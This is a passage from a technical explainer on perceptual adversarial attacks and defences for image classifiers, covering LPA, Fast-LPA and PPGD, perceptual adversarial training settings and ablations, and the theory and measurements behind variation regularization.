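The Newton projection undoes about half of the change to the second pixel, which accounts for most of the LPIPS distance, and leaves the change to the first almost intact. Bisection reduces both changes and the rise in loss by 31%. On real networks, however, neither projection always gives the stronger attack.

The paper is inconsistent about which projection it uses, describing both bisection and Newton's method as the one used throughout. The commands in *perceptual-advex* specify Newton's method for CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet-100 command relies on the default setting. The published ImageNet-100 results probably also used Newton's method, because a PAT-trained model's 2.4% accuracy under LPA in the main results matches the Newton figure in a separate comparison, where bisection gave 4.2%.

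### LPA and its penalty

LPA replaces the constraint with a penalty, as Carlini and Wagner did in their well-known L2 and L∞ attacks. It maximizes

$$L(f(\tilde{x}),y)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;d(\tilde{x},x)-\epsilon\big)$$

The penalty is zero while the image is within the bound. Outside, it grows in proportion to the excess distance, and the weight λ determines how steeply. (This λ is unrelated to the one that weights the regularizer in VR.)

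The right weight λ depends on how quickly the loss rises with distance. In the two-pixel example, the loss rises by 1.005 per unit of LPIPS distance in the most efficient direction. If λ is below 1.005, moving further in that direction always adds more loss than penalty, so the objective has no maximum. If λ is above 1.005, the best image is exactly on the bound.

A very large λ is not ideal either, because the penalty then drowns out the loss. Suppose both pixels have changed by the same amount and the image is just outside the bound. The gradient of the LPIPS distance is then about (0.0995, 9.95), so the gradient that LPA follows is (1 − 0.0995λ, 1 − 9.95λ):

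| λ | Gradient | Effect of the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.999, 0.900) | Raises both pixels almost as if there were no bound |
| 0.1 | (0.990, 0.005) | Raises almost only the first pixel |
| 1 | (0.90, −8.95) | Mostly lowers the second pixel |
| 10 | (0.005, −98.5) | Lowers only the second pixel |

At λ = 0.1, LPA's step direction is nearly the one that PPGD's formula gives, although LPA never computes J<sup>⊤</sup>J. The penalty gradient shows where LPIPS is sensitive, but it applies only when the image is outside the bound, and inside it LPA follows the gradient of the loss alone.

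Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, cite earlier evidence that the best penalty weight λ varies by orders of magnitude between images and models. LPA therefore searches for λ in five rounds of gradient steps. It starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten after any round that ends outside the bound, so λ can reach 100 in the fifth round. In the printed pseudocode, each round continues from the previous round's image, so a low λ lets the loss rise freely at first and higher values then pull the image back. If the image is still outside the bound after the fifth round, LPA projects it back.

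LPA also controls the LPIPS length of its steps, but with less computation than PPGD. It scales the gradient to an L2 length of one, moves a small trial distance in that direction, and measures the resulting LPIPS distance. If a trial move of 0.1 gives an LPIPS distance of 0.2, LPIPS grows at a rate of 2 in that direction, so a step of LPIPS size η needs a pixel change of length η/2. The size η starts at about ε and decays exponentially to ε/10 over each round, so early steps can cross the whole permitted region and later steps make finer adjustments near its edge.

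Both attacks can use distances other than LPIPS. LPA needs only a distance with usable gradients, while PPGD needs one that compares feature vectors, as LPIPS does. *R-LPIPS* uses both attacks but replaces LPIPS with a version trained to withstand adversarial examples.

### Fast-LPA

Five rounds of search for each image would take too long in adversarial training. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore use Fast-LPA, which makes a single pass with a rising λ and leaves out the final projection. For an image x, a bound ε and T steps, it works as follows:

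1. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to x, and call the result the current image.
2. For each step t from 1 to T:
   - Set the penalty weight λ to 10<sup>t/T</sup> and the step size η to ε × 0.1<sup>t/T</sup>.
   - Compute the margin loss minus λ times any LPIPS distance beyond ε, and take its gradient with respect to the pixels.
   - Divide the gradient by its L2 length to obtain a direction.
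   - Move the current image by 0.1 in that direction as a trial, measure the LPIPS distance between the two, and divide it by 0.1 to obtain the rate m.
   - Discard the trial and move the current image by η/m in the same direction.
3. Return the current image, even if it is outside the bound.

During training, the attack takes ten steps. With ε = 0.5, λ rises from 1.26 at the first step to 10 at the last, while the step size falls from 0.40 to 0.05. The first two steps have a combined size of 0.71, enough to take the image well past the bound. The remaining steps are smaller and have a heavier penalty, so they tend to move the image back toward the bound, though they don't always bring it within the bound.

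Laidlaw and colleagues tested this schedule by training CIFAR-10 models with parts of it removed. Union accuracy over L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv was 21.9% with the full schedule, 17.2% without the shrinking steps, 8.1% without the rising λ and 19.6% without either. They conclude that PAT works best with both. However, unseen mean accuracy, their other measure, was higher with neither part (49.2%) than with the full schedule (45.6%). The schedule seems to help more against the hardest attack for each image than on average.

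Leaving out the projection saves time, and images slightly outside the bound are still useful for training. It also makes the trained model more robust. When Laidlaw and colleagues added a projection, union accuracy fell from 21.9% to 5.8%, while clean accuracy rose from 82.4% to 83.9%. A model trained without projection at a smaller bound of 0.4 had similar union and clean accuracy, at 4.9% and 84.1%. They infer that Fast-LPA without projection acts like an attack with a larger bound, so PAT's training images can be farther from the originals than the nominal bound allows.

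In a test, by contrast, every attacked image must stay within the LPIPS bound. Counting Fast-LPA's images outside the bound as successful attacks would understate the model's robustness. Discarding them would overstate it, because a better attack might have fooled the model with an image within the bound.

### How the attacks compare with other solvers

Liang and colleagues measured how often each attack breaks the bound and how often it succeeds, counting an attack as successful only if the image is within the bound. They attacked a PAT-trained model from *perceptual-advex* on all 5,000 ImageNet-100 validation images at a bound of 0.5. They compared the attacks with their own method, PWCF, which uses a general-purpose solver for constrained problems and checks whether its solution meets the constraint. They also tried cross-entropy, the usual training loss, in place of the margin loss.

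| Attack | Outside the bound, margin loss | Success, margin loss | Success, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-LPA | 41.6% | 56.8% | 3.5% |
| PPGD | 0% | 38.5% | 25.5% |
| LPA | 0% | 97.0% | 80.5% |
| PWCF | 0% | 100% | 93.6% |

With the margin loss, LPA comes within three points of a perfect score, so a better solver could improve on it only slightly at this bound. All four methods do worse with cross-entropy, which supports the choice of the margin loss. PPGD is much weaker than LPA here, and weaker than in the original paper, where an AlexNet-bounded PAT model misclassified 69% of images under PPGD at the same bound. The two groups may have run PPGD with different settings.

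Liang and colleagues also used PWCF to search for the smallest LPIPS change that fools the model. For each of 85 images, they found one well below 0.5, and they conclude that 0.5 is too large to be a reasonable bound. Their result shows that the model is fragile, but not that the bound is too large, because the bound is meant to allow changes that people hardly notice. The result does mean that a test at 0.5 can hardly distinguish between models that all fail at much smaller changes.

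LPA looks weaker when the aim is to find the smallest change. Rony and colleagues ran it repeatedly with different bounds to find the smallest at which it succeeded, and compared it with their own attack, ALMA, which adjusts the penalty weight at every step. On CIFAR-10, the median distance was 0.054 for LPA and 0.006 for ALMA, with about the same amount of computation; on ImageNet, it was 0.058 for LPA and 0.011 for ALMA. Each figure combines results from three models, two of them adversarially trained. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LPA, which Laidlaw and colleagues designed for a fixed bound, but it shows that LPA can miss adversarial examples much closer to the original than those it finds.

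*MultiRobustBench* (2023), a benchmark of robustness to several kinds of attack, measures accuracy at LPIPS bounds from 0.025 to 0.5 in steps of 0.025. It counts an image as correctly classified only if the model withstands both PPGD and LPA, which is a stricter test than either attack alone. At the smallest bounds, both attacks may miss adversarial examples that a method such as ALMA would find, so the measured accuracy may be too high.

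## Training with perceptual attacks

PAT is ordinary adversarial training with Fast-LPA as the attack. Laidlaw and colleagues write its objective as

$$\min_{\theta_f}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{d(\tilde{x},x)\le\epsilon} L_{ce}(f(\tilde{x}),y)\Big]$$

Here θ<sub>f</sub> is the classifier's weights, d is the LPIPS distance, and L<sub>ce</sub> is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct class. This is the objective of Mądry and colleagues with the NPTM as the permitted set.

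The formula has cross-entropy in both the attack and the training, but Fast-LPA actually maximizes the margin loss. The two losses are closely linked. If m is the margin loss and there are K classes, then

$$\log(1+e^{m})\;\le\;L_{ce}\;\le\;\log\big(1+(K-1)e^{m}\big)$$

This holds because cross-entropy equals the logarithm of 1 plus a sum of K − 1 terms, one for each wrong class, and the largest of these terms is e<sup>m</sup>. For example, if a ten-class classifier has a margin loss of −1.8 on a cat photograph, its cross-entropy is between 0.15 and 0.91. If an attack raises the margin loss to 1, the cross-entropy rises to between 1.31 and 3.24. A large increase in one loss brings a large increase in the other, although the image with the highest margin loss does not always have the highest cross-entropy.

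### One training step

On CIFAR-10, a training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 50 training images and apply the usual random augmentation.
2. Classify the images with the current weights and note which ones the classifier gets right.
3. Run ten steps of Fast-LPA on those images, and leave the misclassified ones unaltered.
4. Standardize the colour channels, classify the whole batch, and compute the average cross-entropy.
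5. Find the gradient of this average with respect to the weights, and update the weights by stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

With 50,000 training images, one pass through the data takes 1,000 such steps, and the full training takes 100,000.

Fast-LPA attacks only images that the classifier already gets right. A new classifier gets about one image in ten right by chance, so most images in the first batches are unaltered. The share of attacked images grows as the classifier improves.

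In self-bounded PAT, every update also changes the set of images within the bound. The update treats the attacked images as fixed, as is usual in adversarial training, so it does not directly reward shrinking that set. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the distance is usable from the first few passes because LPIPS agrees with human judgements to some degree even with an untrained network.

The published settings are:

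| Setting | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | ResNet-50, 23.5 million parameters | ResNet-50, 23.7 million parameters |
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum 0.9 | SGD with momentum 0.9 |
| Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Batch size | 50 | 128 |
| Passes through the data | 100 | 90 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Passes at which the learning rate falls tenfold | 75, 90 | 30, 60, 80 |
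| Fast-LPA steps | 10 | 10 |
| Bound, self-bounded PAT | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Bound, AlexNet-bounded PAT | 1.0 | 0.25 |

The ImageNet-100 bounds come from the training commands in *perceptual-advex*. The paper's text gives 100 training passes for all experiments, but its list of settings gives 90 for ImageNet-100. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same optimizer settings for their models trained on L∞, L2 and other narrow attacks, so these settings do not explain the differences between PAT and those models.

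### The bound and the network that measures it

A larger bound makes the training attack stronger, but the same bound is stricter with one distance network than with another. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared each training bound with the average distance of the CIFAR-10 test attacks, which is 1.13 with AlexNet and 0.88 with a PAT-trained ResNet-50. Dividing these averages by the training bound shows how far the average test attack lies beyond it:

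| Distance network | Training bound | Average test attack beyond the bound | Union accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.5 | 126% | 2.1% | 86.6% |
| AlexNet | 0.7 | 61% | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| AlexNet | 1.0 | 13% | 27.8% | 71.6% |
| Classifier itself | 0.4 | 120% | 4.9% | 84.1% |
| Classifier itself | 0.5 | 76% | 21.9% | 82.4% |

Dai and colleagues trained the AlexNet-bounded model at 0.5, and Laidlaw and colleagues trained the other four.

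For both networks, a modest increase in the bound has a large effect on accuracy. With AlexNet, raising the bound from 0.5 to 0.7 increases union accuracy by 14.6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 6.6 points. Raising it further to 1.0 is a less favourable trade-off, adding 11.1 points of union accuracy but losing 8.4 points of clean accuracy. With the classifier's own distance, union accuracy more than quadruples when the bound increases by just 0.1.

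Most of this gain comes from resistance to warping. At the smallest AlexNet bound, StAdv does the most damage. As the bound grows, accuracy under StAdv rises steeply, while accuracy under L∞ and L2 attacks falls. At a bound of 1.0, L∞ is the hardest of the four attacks, with an accuracy of 28.7%. Union accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy under any single attack, and it is already close to that figure. A larger bound would therefore probably not help unless it also reversed the decline in L∞ accuracy.

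The AlexNet-bounded model at 0.5 comes from a different group, so its result calls for some caution. Dai and colleagues built on the official PAT code, used its CIFAR-10 AlexNet, and tested the model from the final training epoch. They do not say whether they attacked only correctly classified images. Differences in setup or chance may explain some of the gap between 0.5 and 0.7, since neither group reports repeated runs for these models. But the self-bounded models at 0.4 and 0.5 come from the same group and show an equally steep rise.

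Laidlaw and colleagues use the distances to explain why AlexNet-bounded PAT does better on CIFAR-10 than self-bounded PAT in their main results. On average, the test attacks exceed the AlexNet-bounded model's training bound of 1.0 by only 13%, but they exceed the self-bounded model's bound of 0.5 by 76%. On this account, the advantage comes from training on stronger attacks, not from AlexNet providing a better distance for training.

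To check this, they trained the AlexNet-bounded model at 0.7. They estimated that the average test attack would then be about 80% beyond the bound, comparable to the self-bounded model at 0.5, and the results did become more similar. However, the correct figure is 61%, since 1.13 divided by 0.7 is 1.61. The AlexNet-bounded model at 0.7 therefore had the easier task, but its union accuracy was still lower, at 16.7% against 21.9%. Its unseen mean accuracy was almost the same, at 45.3% against 45.6%.

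The explanation still accounts for the large differences. The two models for which the average test attack is more than twice the training bound both have union accuracies below 5%, although only one of them uses AlexNet. But the explanation is too coarse to rank models with similar ratios. An average over four attacks can hide a large gap for the one attack that determines union accuracy. Also, the distance of 0.88 comes from one trained network, while the distance in self-bounded PAT changes throughout training.

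The ImageNet-100 results fit the same pattern. The published commands use a bound of 0.25 for both versions, but AlexNet distances on that dataset are about twice as large as ResNet-50 distances, so the AlexNet bound is effectively about half as large. As expected with a tighter bound, the AlexNet-bounded model has lower union accuracy than the self-bounded one (25.5% against 32.5%) and higher clean accuracy (75.7% against 72.6%). Laidlaw and colleagues describe the two as similar, but they did not adjust the bounds for the difference in scale.

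The best bound also depends on what the classifier must withstand. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, trained classifiers on L∞ attacks and tested them on CIFAR-10 images with random blur, noise, weather effects and digital distortions. A bound of 1/255 gave 82.7% accuracy on these images. The usual bound of 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly less than the 74.5% of a classifier without adversarial training. Because no attacker chooses these distortions, a large bound loses more in clean accuracy than it gains in robustness.

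### Which images to attack

PAT tends to reduce accuracy on clean images. To limit this loss, Laidlaw and colleagues attack only the images that the classifier already labels correctly, an idea they took from earlier work by Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman. If the classifier already mistakes a cat for a dog, attacking that image makes it even harder to classify, and the classifier can't learn from the easier original.

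In their CIFAR-10 tests of self-bounded PAT at 0.5, attacking every image gave a union accuracy of 26.8% and a clean accuracy of 74.5%, while attacking only the correctly classified images gave 21.9% and 82.4%. The selective version loses about five points of union accuracy and gains about eight points of clean accuracy. It also saves time because Fast-LPA has fewer images to process.

The difference in robustness is larger in relative terms. After training with selective attacks, the share of test images the model classifies correctly under all four attacks is 27% of its accuracy without an attack. Attacking every image during training raises this ratio to 36%. Unseen mean accuracy hardly changes, at 45.6% with selective attacks and 46.6% when every image is attacked, so the choice matters mostly for the hardest attack on each image.

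Attacking every image also brings the self-bounded model close to the AlexNet-bounded model at 1.0, which has a union accuracy of 27.8% and a clean accuracy of 71.6%. The self-bounded model can therefore achieve much of the AlexNet-bounded model's advantage in the main results without AlexNet, with a similar drop in clean accuracy.

### Projection and the attack schedule

Adding a projection to Fast-LPA cuts union accuracy from 21.9% to 5.8%, about the same drop as lowering the bound from 0.5 to 0.4. If Laidlaw and colleagues are right that the drop comes from a smaller effective bound, skipping the projection enlarges that bound by about a quarter.

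The match is only approximate. The model with projection at 0.5 has an unseen mean accuracy of 41.4%, compared with 36.3% for the model without projection at 0.4. The model with projection also does better under each of the four narrow attacks. The effective bound explains the collapse in union accuracy well, but projection seems to change the training images in other ways too. Without projection, the distances may vary more, with some images far outside the bound and others well within it.

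If skipping the projection enlarges the bound by about a quarter, the test attacks exceed the training attacks by less than the published ratios suggest. For self-bounded PAT at 0.5, the effective bound would be about 0.63, and the average test attack would exceed it by 41% instead of 76%. For AlexNet-bounded PAT at 1.0, the effective bound would be about 1.25, which is larger than the average test distance of 1.13. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test projection with AlexNet, so the 1.25 figure is an extrapolation. If it is right, the most robust CIFAR-10 model was trained on attacks at least as large as the average attack in its evaluation, measured by LPIPS distance. That would support Dai and colleagues' objection that PAT's training attack already contains much of what the tests include.

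The schedule within Fast-LPA probably also affects the effective bound. When the penalty weight λ is held fixed instead of increasing, union accuracy drops to 8.1% and clean accuracy rises to 85.1%, the same combination that projection produces. A high fixed λ could explain this by keeping the images closer to the originals from the first step, but this is a guess because Laidlaw and colleagues do not report the fixed value they used.

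Removing the shrinking steps as well brings union accuracy back up to 19.6%. Large steps at the end of the attack can push an image well past the bound, with no later steps to correct it, which may offset the effect of the fixed λ. Each version was trained only once, so the full schedule's remaining 2.3-point lead is weak evidence that it is better than no schedule. The evidence against removing only the rising λ is stronger, because that version does worse on both union and unseen mean accuracy.

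### One nominal bound, many results

Seven CIFAR-10 models in these experiments could all carry the description "PAT at ε = 0.5":

| Version of PAT at 0.5 | Union accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-bounded, attacking every image | 26.8% | 74.5% |
| Self-bounded, default settings | 21.9% | 82.4% |
| Self-bounded, fixed λ and fixed step size | 19.6% | 82.1% |
| Self-bounded, fixed step size | 17.2% | 82.7% |
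| Self-bounded, fixed λ | 8.1% | 85.1% |
| Self-bounded, with projection | 5.8% | 83.9% |
| AlexNet-bounded | 2.1% | 86.6% |

Union accuracy varies by a factor of almost thirteen. It is lowest in the models with the highest clean accuracy, and the three models with clean accuracy above 83% all have union accuracy below 10%. Differences in the effective strength of the training attack would produce this pattern, so a PAT model with unusually high clean accuracy may have trained on attacks too weak to protect it.

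Comparisons between PAT and other methods are hard to interpret without these details. For example, Kireev and colleagues compare PAT with their own method, which perturbs the activations in the classifier's layers as a substitute for searching within an LPIPS bound and requires less computation. Their model resists LPIPS-bounded attacks on CIFAR-10 better than their PAT model does. But they chose the main settings of each model for accuracy on randomly distorted images, and in their L∞ experiments small bounds worked best for that goal. They may therefore have trained their PAT model with a smaller effective bound than a model intended to resist attacks would use, so the comparison does not show which method is better when the training attacks are equally strong.

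Papers that report PAT results should therefore state the bound, the network that computes the distance, whether projection is used, the attack schedule and which images are attacked. Ideally, they should also give the measured distances of the training images, since these show the effective bound directly. A new defence with a union accuracy of 15% would have seven times the union accuracy of the AlexNet-bounded model at 0.5, but a lower one than the self-bounded model with default settings at the same nominal bound.

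## Variation regularization: the bound behind it and how it is trained

PAT improves robustness to unseen attacks by training on a broader source threat model. VR instead adds a penalty to the training loss, and it can be used with any source threat model. The penalty is large when the model produces very different outputs for two versions of the same image that the source threat model allows. Dai and colleagues derived it from a bound on how much worse a model can do on a larger target threat model than on its source.

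### Source risk and target risk

Let N(x) be the set of images that a threat model N permits for an original image x, including x itself. The adversarial risk of a classifier f is its average worst-case loss over that set:

$$L_N(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\tilde{x}\in N(x)}\ell\big(f(\tilde{x}),y\big)\Big]$$

The source risk L<sub>S</sub> is this average for the source threat model. The target risk L<sub>T</sub> is the same average for the target threat model, which in this theory contains the source threat model.

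Both risks are averages over all the images the model might ever meet, so developers cannot compute them. They can only estimate the worst-case loss on their training images, written L̂<sub>S</sub>. The gap between this figure and the target risk has two parts:

$$L_T-\hat{L}_S=\underbrace{\big(L_S-\hat{L}_S\big)}_{\text{sample gap}}+\underbrace{\big(L_T-L_S\big)}_{\text{threat-model gap}}$$

The sample gap is the increase in loss from new images under the same attack, and the threat-model gap is the further increase from a stronger attack. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.5 on its training images under the source attack, 0.9 on new images under the same attack, and 2.4 on new images under the target attack. The sample gap is 0.4 and the threat-model gap is 1.5. Several earlier papers had bounded the sample gap, but Dai and colleagues knew of none that had bounded the threat-model gap.

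They say that a training method generalizes to a target T if, with high probability over the choice of training images, L<sub>T</sub> exceeds L<sub>S</sub> by at most an amount that depends on T. This amount can be infinite, because no method could withstand an attacker who is allowed to replace the whole image.

### Variation and the bound

To bound the threat-model gap, split the classifier into a feature extractor h and a final classifier g, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). The variation of h over a threat model N is the largest distance between the features of any two permitted images, a and b, averaged over all original images:

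$$\mathcal{V}(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a,\,b\,\in\,N(x)}\big\lVert h(a)-h(b)\big\rVert_2\Big]$$

For example, suppose a two-class model gives a photograph the logits (5, 3), and the threat model permits two altered versions with logits (4, 4) and (8, 3). The altered versions' logits are 1.41 and 3 away from the original's, but 4.12 away from each other. This image therefore contributes 4.12 to the variation, regardless of its correct label.

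The bound needs two assumptions about how fast things can change. The loss may change by at most ρ times any change in the logits, and the output of g may change by at most σ times any change in the features. These limits are called Lipschitz constants. The proof then takes four steps for each image x:

1. Let x<sub>1</sub> be the image in T(x) with the highest loss and x<sub>2</sub> the image in S(x) with the highest loss. The threat-model gap for x is ℓ(f(x<sub>1</sub>), y) − ℓ(f(x<sub>2</sub>), y).
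2. By the limit on the loss, this is at most ρ‖f(x<sub>1</sub>) − f(x<sub>2</sub>)‖.
3. By the limit on g, this is at most ρσ‖h(x<sub>1</sub>) − h(x<sub>2</sub>)‖.
4. Since S(x) lies inside T(x), both images belong to T(x), so their features are no further apart than those of the most distant pair in T(x).

Averaging over all images gives

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal{V}(h,T)$$

For cross-entropy, ρ is √2, or about 1.41. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the list of predicted probabilities, minus 1 at the correct class. Its length is at most √2, reached when the model puts all its probability on one wrong class and the gradient has one entry of 1 and one of −1. Dai and colleagues take h to be the whole network in most of their experiments, so they measure variation in the logits and σ is 1. The target loss then exceeds the source loss by at most √2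 times the target variation.

Step 4 makes the bound pessimistic because it treats the two worst images as the most distant pair. If the target were identical to the source, the true gap would be zero, but the bound would still be 1.41 times the variation. A tighter version in the same paper compares each target image with the source image whose features are nearest. Suppose h outputs a single number, ranging from −1 to 1 over the source and from −1.5 to 1.5 over the target. The target variation is then 3, but no target image is more than 0.5 from the source. Both versions require the target threat model, which the developers do not have during training.

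### Expansion functions

Developers can measure variation over the source, so the theory needs a link from source variation to target variation. Dai and colleagues call this link an expansion function. It is an increasing function s, with s(0) = 0 and no jump at zero, such that

$$\mathcal{V}(h,T)\le s\big(\mathcal{V}(h,S)\big)$$

for every feature extractor h that the model could learn. If such a function exists, the threat-model gap is at most ρσ·s(V(h, S)), and lowering the source variation lowers this limit even if nobody knows what T is.

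No expansion function exists if the source contains only the original image, as in ordinary training without attacks. The source variation is then zero for every extractor, while the target variation can be any size. s(0) would have to be positive to bound the target variation, but an expansion function must be zero at zero. The only exception is a model restricted to extractors whose output never changes.

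Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists for linear extractors, h(x) = Wx + b, when the source is an L-p ball (all changes up to some L-p length) and the target adds another such ball. They assume that W has a bounded condition number, meaning that W stretches no direction more than B times as much as any other. For an L∞ source and a larger L∞ target, their function is a straight line with slope √n·B·ε<sub>2</sub>/ε<sub>1</sub>, where n is the number of pixel values and ε<sub>1</sub> and ε<sub>2</sub> are the source and target bounds. On CIFAR-10, increasing the bound from 8/255 to 16/255 gives a slope of at least 111.

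A simpler argument gives a much smaller slope. In a linear extractor, doubling every pixel change doubles every feature change, so if the target fits inside a copy of the source enlarged c times, the target variation is at most c times the source variation. For a source radius of 8/255 and a target radius of 16/255, c is 2. This argument does not use the condition number, so the assumption that it is bounded matters less for L-p balls than the theorem suggests. The assumption would matter for a source that leaves out some directions. If a source changed only the first of two pixels, an extractor that gave that pixel zero weight and the second a large weight would have zero source variation. A bounded condition number rules out such an extractor.

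Neural networks are not linear, and Dai and colleagues say it is unclear whether they have expansion functions in general. A simple example shows that some sets of networks have none. If each image is a single pixel with brightness 0.5, the source might allow changes of up to 0.03 and the target up to 0.06. A network can compute M·max(0, x − 0.53), where x is the pixel's brightness after the change. Its output is zero for every source image but reaches 0.03M at the edge of the target. Since M can be arbitrarily large, no expansion function covers every such network. Whether lower source variation helps in practice therefore depends on which networks training produces.

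### Measurements on 315 checkpoints

To find out, Dai and colleagues trained 15 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against L∞ or L2 attacks, with and without variation regularization. They saved each network every ten passes through the data and once more at its best performance, which gave 21 checkpoints per network and 315 in all. They measured the source and target variation of the logits for each checkpoint and found the lowest straight line through the origin with no checkpoint above it.

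The table compares the slopes Dai and colleagues report for these lines with the slope that the scaling argument implies for a linear extractor.

| Source | Target | Measured slope | Slope for a linear extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | L∞, 16/255 | 1.72 | 2 |
| L∞, 8/255 | Source plus L2, 0.5 | 1.00 | at most 15.9 |
| L2, 0.5 | Source plus L∞, 8/255 | 16.12 | at most 3.5 |
| L2, 0.5 | L2, 1 | 1.14 | 2 |

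Some line lies above any finite set of points with positive source variation, so the line alone is not evidence for an expansion function. Its slope is more informative. With the L∞ source, the slope is low for both targets and also for StAdv, at 1.29. For these networks, small logit changes under L∞ attack came with fairly small changes under the other attacks.

The L2 results are harder to trust. Doubling the L2 bound raised the limit on variation by only 14%, whereas it would double the variation of a linear extractor. Adding L∞ attacks raised the limit by a factor of 16, whereas a linear extractor would allow at most a factor of 3.5. In a separate test on linear extractors with artificial data, a fivefold larger L2 bound gave slopes almost exactly equal to the expected 5. Nonlinearity could explain the difference, but so could a search that stops well short of the L2 bound. In that case,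 raising the bound would change little, and the L2 variation would be underestimated relative to the L∞ variation.

Dai and colleagues also tried StAdv as the source attack, with 60 checkpoints. A straight line fits these results poorly because target variation rises much faster when source variation is near zero. The slope to an L∞ target was 28.61. Low variation under StAdv's warping is therefore weak evidence of low variation under pixel noise, although the reverse relationship looked fairly strong.

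### Predicted and true losses

With these slopes, the bound predicts a limit on the target loss from quantities measured on the source. Dai and colleagues compared the predictions with the losses they measured on ResNet-18:

| Source and target | VR | Source variation | Source loss | Predicted target loss | True target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ 8/255 to L∞ 16/255 | No | 4.90 | 0.93 | 12.85 | 2.44 |
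| L∞ 8/255 to L∞ 16/255 | Yes | 0.98 | 1.26 | 3.64 | 1.76 |
| L∞ 8/255 to StAdv 0.05 | No | 4.90 | 0.93 | 9.87 | 5.13 |
| L∞ 8/255 to StAdv 0.05 | Yes | 0.98 | 1.26 | 3.05 | 2.11 |
| L2 0.5 to L2 1 | No | 0.78 | 0.64 | 1.91 | 1.93 |
| L2 0.5 to L2 1 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

The top two predictions use the same slope, 2.43, which is the Lipschitz constant of cross-entropy multiplied by the measured expansion slope (√2 × 1.72). Without VR, the predicted rise in loss is 12.85 − 0.93 = 11.92, or 2.43 per unit of source variation. With VR, the predicted rise is 3.64 − 1.26 = 2.38 and the source variation is 0.98, which gives the same ratio. VR lowers the prediction only by lowering the source variation.

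VR also lowers the true loss, but by less than it lowers the predicted loss. It cuts source variation and the predicted rise fivefold, but the true rise only threefold, from 1.51 to 0.50. The bound is also very loose, overstating the rise almost eightfold without VR and almost fivefold with it. A model that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of ln 10, or 2.30, on every image. Even with VR, the predicted loss is 3.64, so the bound does not rule out doing worse than this on the target. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be loose and may predict target loss badly.

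In the last two rows, the true loss is higher than its supposed upper bound. A correct bound cannot be exceeded, so at least one measurement must be wrong. For the VR model, the loss rises by 0.66, which requires a target variation of at least 0.66/√2 ≈ 0.47, but the measured slope and source variation allow only 0.23. The theorem uses the true maximum distance between outputs, while any search finds only a lower bound on it. An L2 search that stops before reaching the maximum would explain both this failure and the odd slopes.

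The bound is better as a reason to try VR than as a way to predict robustness. Its most useful prediction is qualitative, that stronger VR brings the target loss closer to the source loss. In these experiments, this happened consistently across L∞, L2 and L1 targets of increasing size.

### Training with AT-VR

AT-VR adds source variation to the usual adversarial training loss. For n training images, the objective is

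$$\min_{f=g\circ h}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2\Big]$$

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary adversarial training. Training involves two separate maximizations, one to find the image that the model classifies worst and one to find the two images whose outputs differ most. Each training step therefore needs three altered versions of every image, which can require up to three times as much computation.

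For an L-p source, the search for the pair is a version of PGD that moves both images at once:

1. Make two copies of x, add different random noise to each, and project both onto the permitted set.
2. Compute the distance v = ‖h(x<sub>1</sub>) − h(x<sub>2</sub>)‖.
3. Move x<sub>1</sub> along the gradient of v with respect to x<sub>1</sub>, and x<sub>2</sub> along the gradient of v with respect to x<sub>2</sub>.
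4. Project both images back onto the permitted set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then return the final distance.

The copies need different noise because identical images have identical outputs, and a distance of zero gives no direction in which to move them apart. Dai and colleagues use ten steps, with a step size of 2/255 for an L∞ bound of 8/255 and 0.075 for an L2 bound of 0.5. They train for 200 passes through the data.

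A suitable λ depends on the source attack, since some attacks change the logits much more than others. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.5 with L∞ attacks and from 0.25 to 1 with L2 attacks. In the table above, the L∞ variation without VR is about six times the L2 variation, so the same λ would make the L∞ penalty about six times as large.

They also tried penalizing variation in the features just before the final fully connected layers instead of in the logits. The bound then includes σ, the Lipschitz constant of those final layers, which the penalty does not limit. In principle, a network could halve its features and double the weights of the final layer. This would halve the feature variation without changing any logit. A penalty on the logits prevents this because no later layer can undo the scaling.

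The method extends to attacks without a simple permitted set. For StAdv, the search optimizes two warps of the same image and subtracts a penalty when either warp is uneven. For ReColorAdv, it optimizes two colour mappings and also clips each colour change to its cap.

### PAT-VR and Fast-LPV

PAT-VR uses the same objective with the NPTM as the source. Fast-LPA finds the image for the classification loss, as in ordinary PAT. To find the pair of images for the variation term, Dai and colleagues adapted Fast-LPA into Fast Lagrangian Perceptual Variation (Fast-LPV), which starts from two copies of the image x with different random noise. At each step, it moves both copies in the direction that increases ‖h(x<sub>1</sub>) − h(x<sub>2</sub>)‖ − τ[max(0, d(x<sub>1</sub>, x) − ε) + max(0, d(x<sub>2</sub>, x) − ε)]. The distance between the two outputs replaces the margin loss, and the LPIPS penalty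 applies to both copies.

The penalty weight τ rises and the steps shrink on the same schedule as in Fast-LPA. The algorithm computes a separate gradient and trial move for each copy, which gives two rates, m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub>, at which LPIPS grows. It divides each copy's step by that copy's rate. After the last step, it returns the distance between the two outputs.

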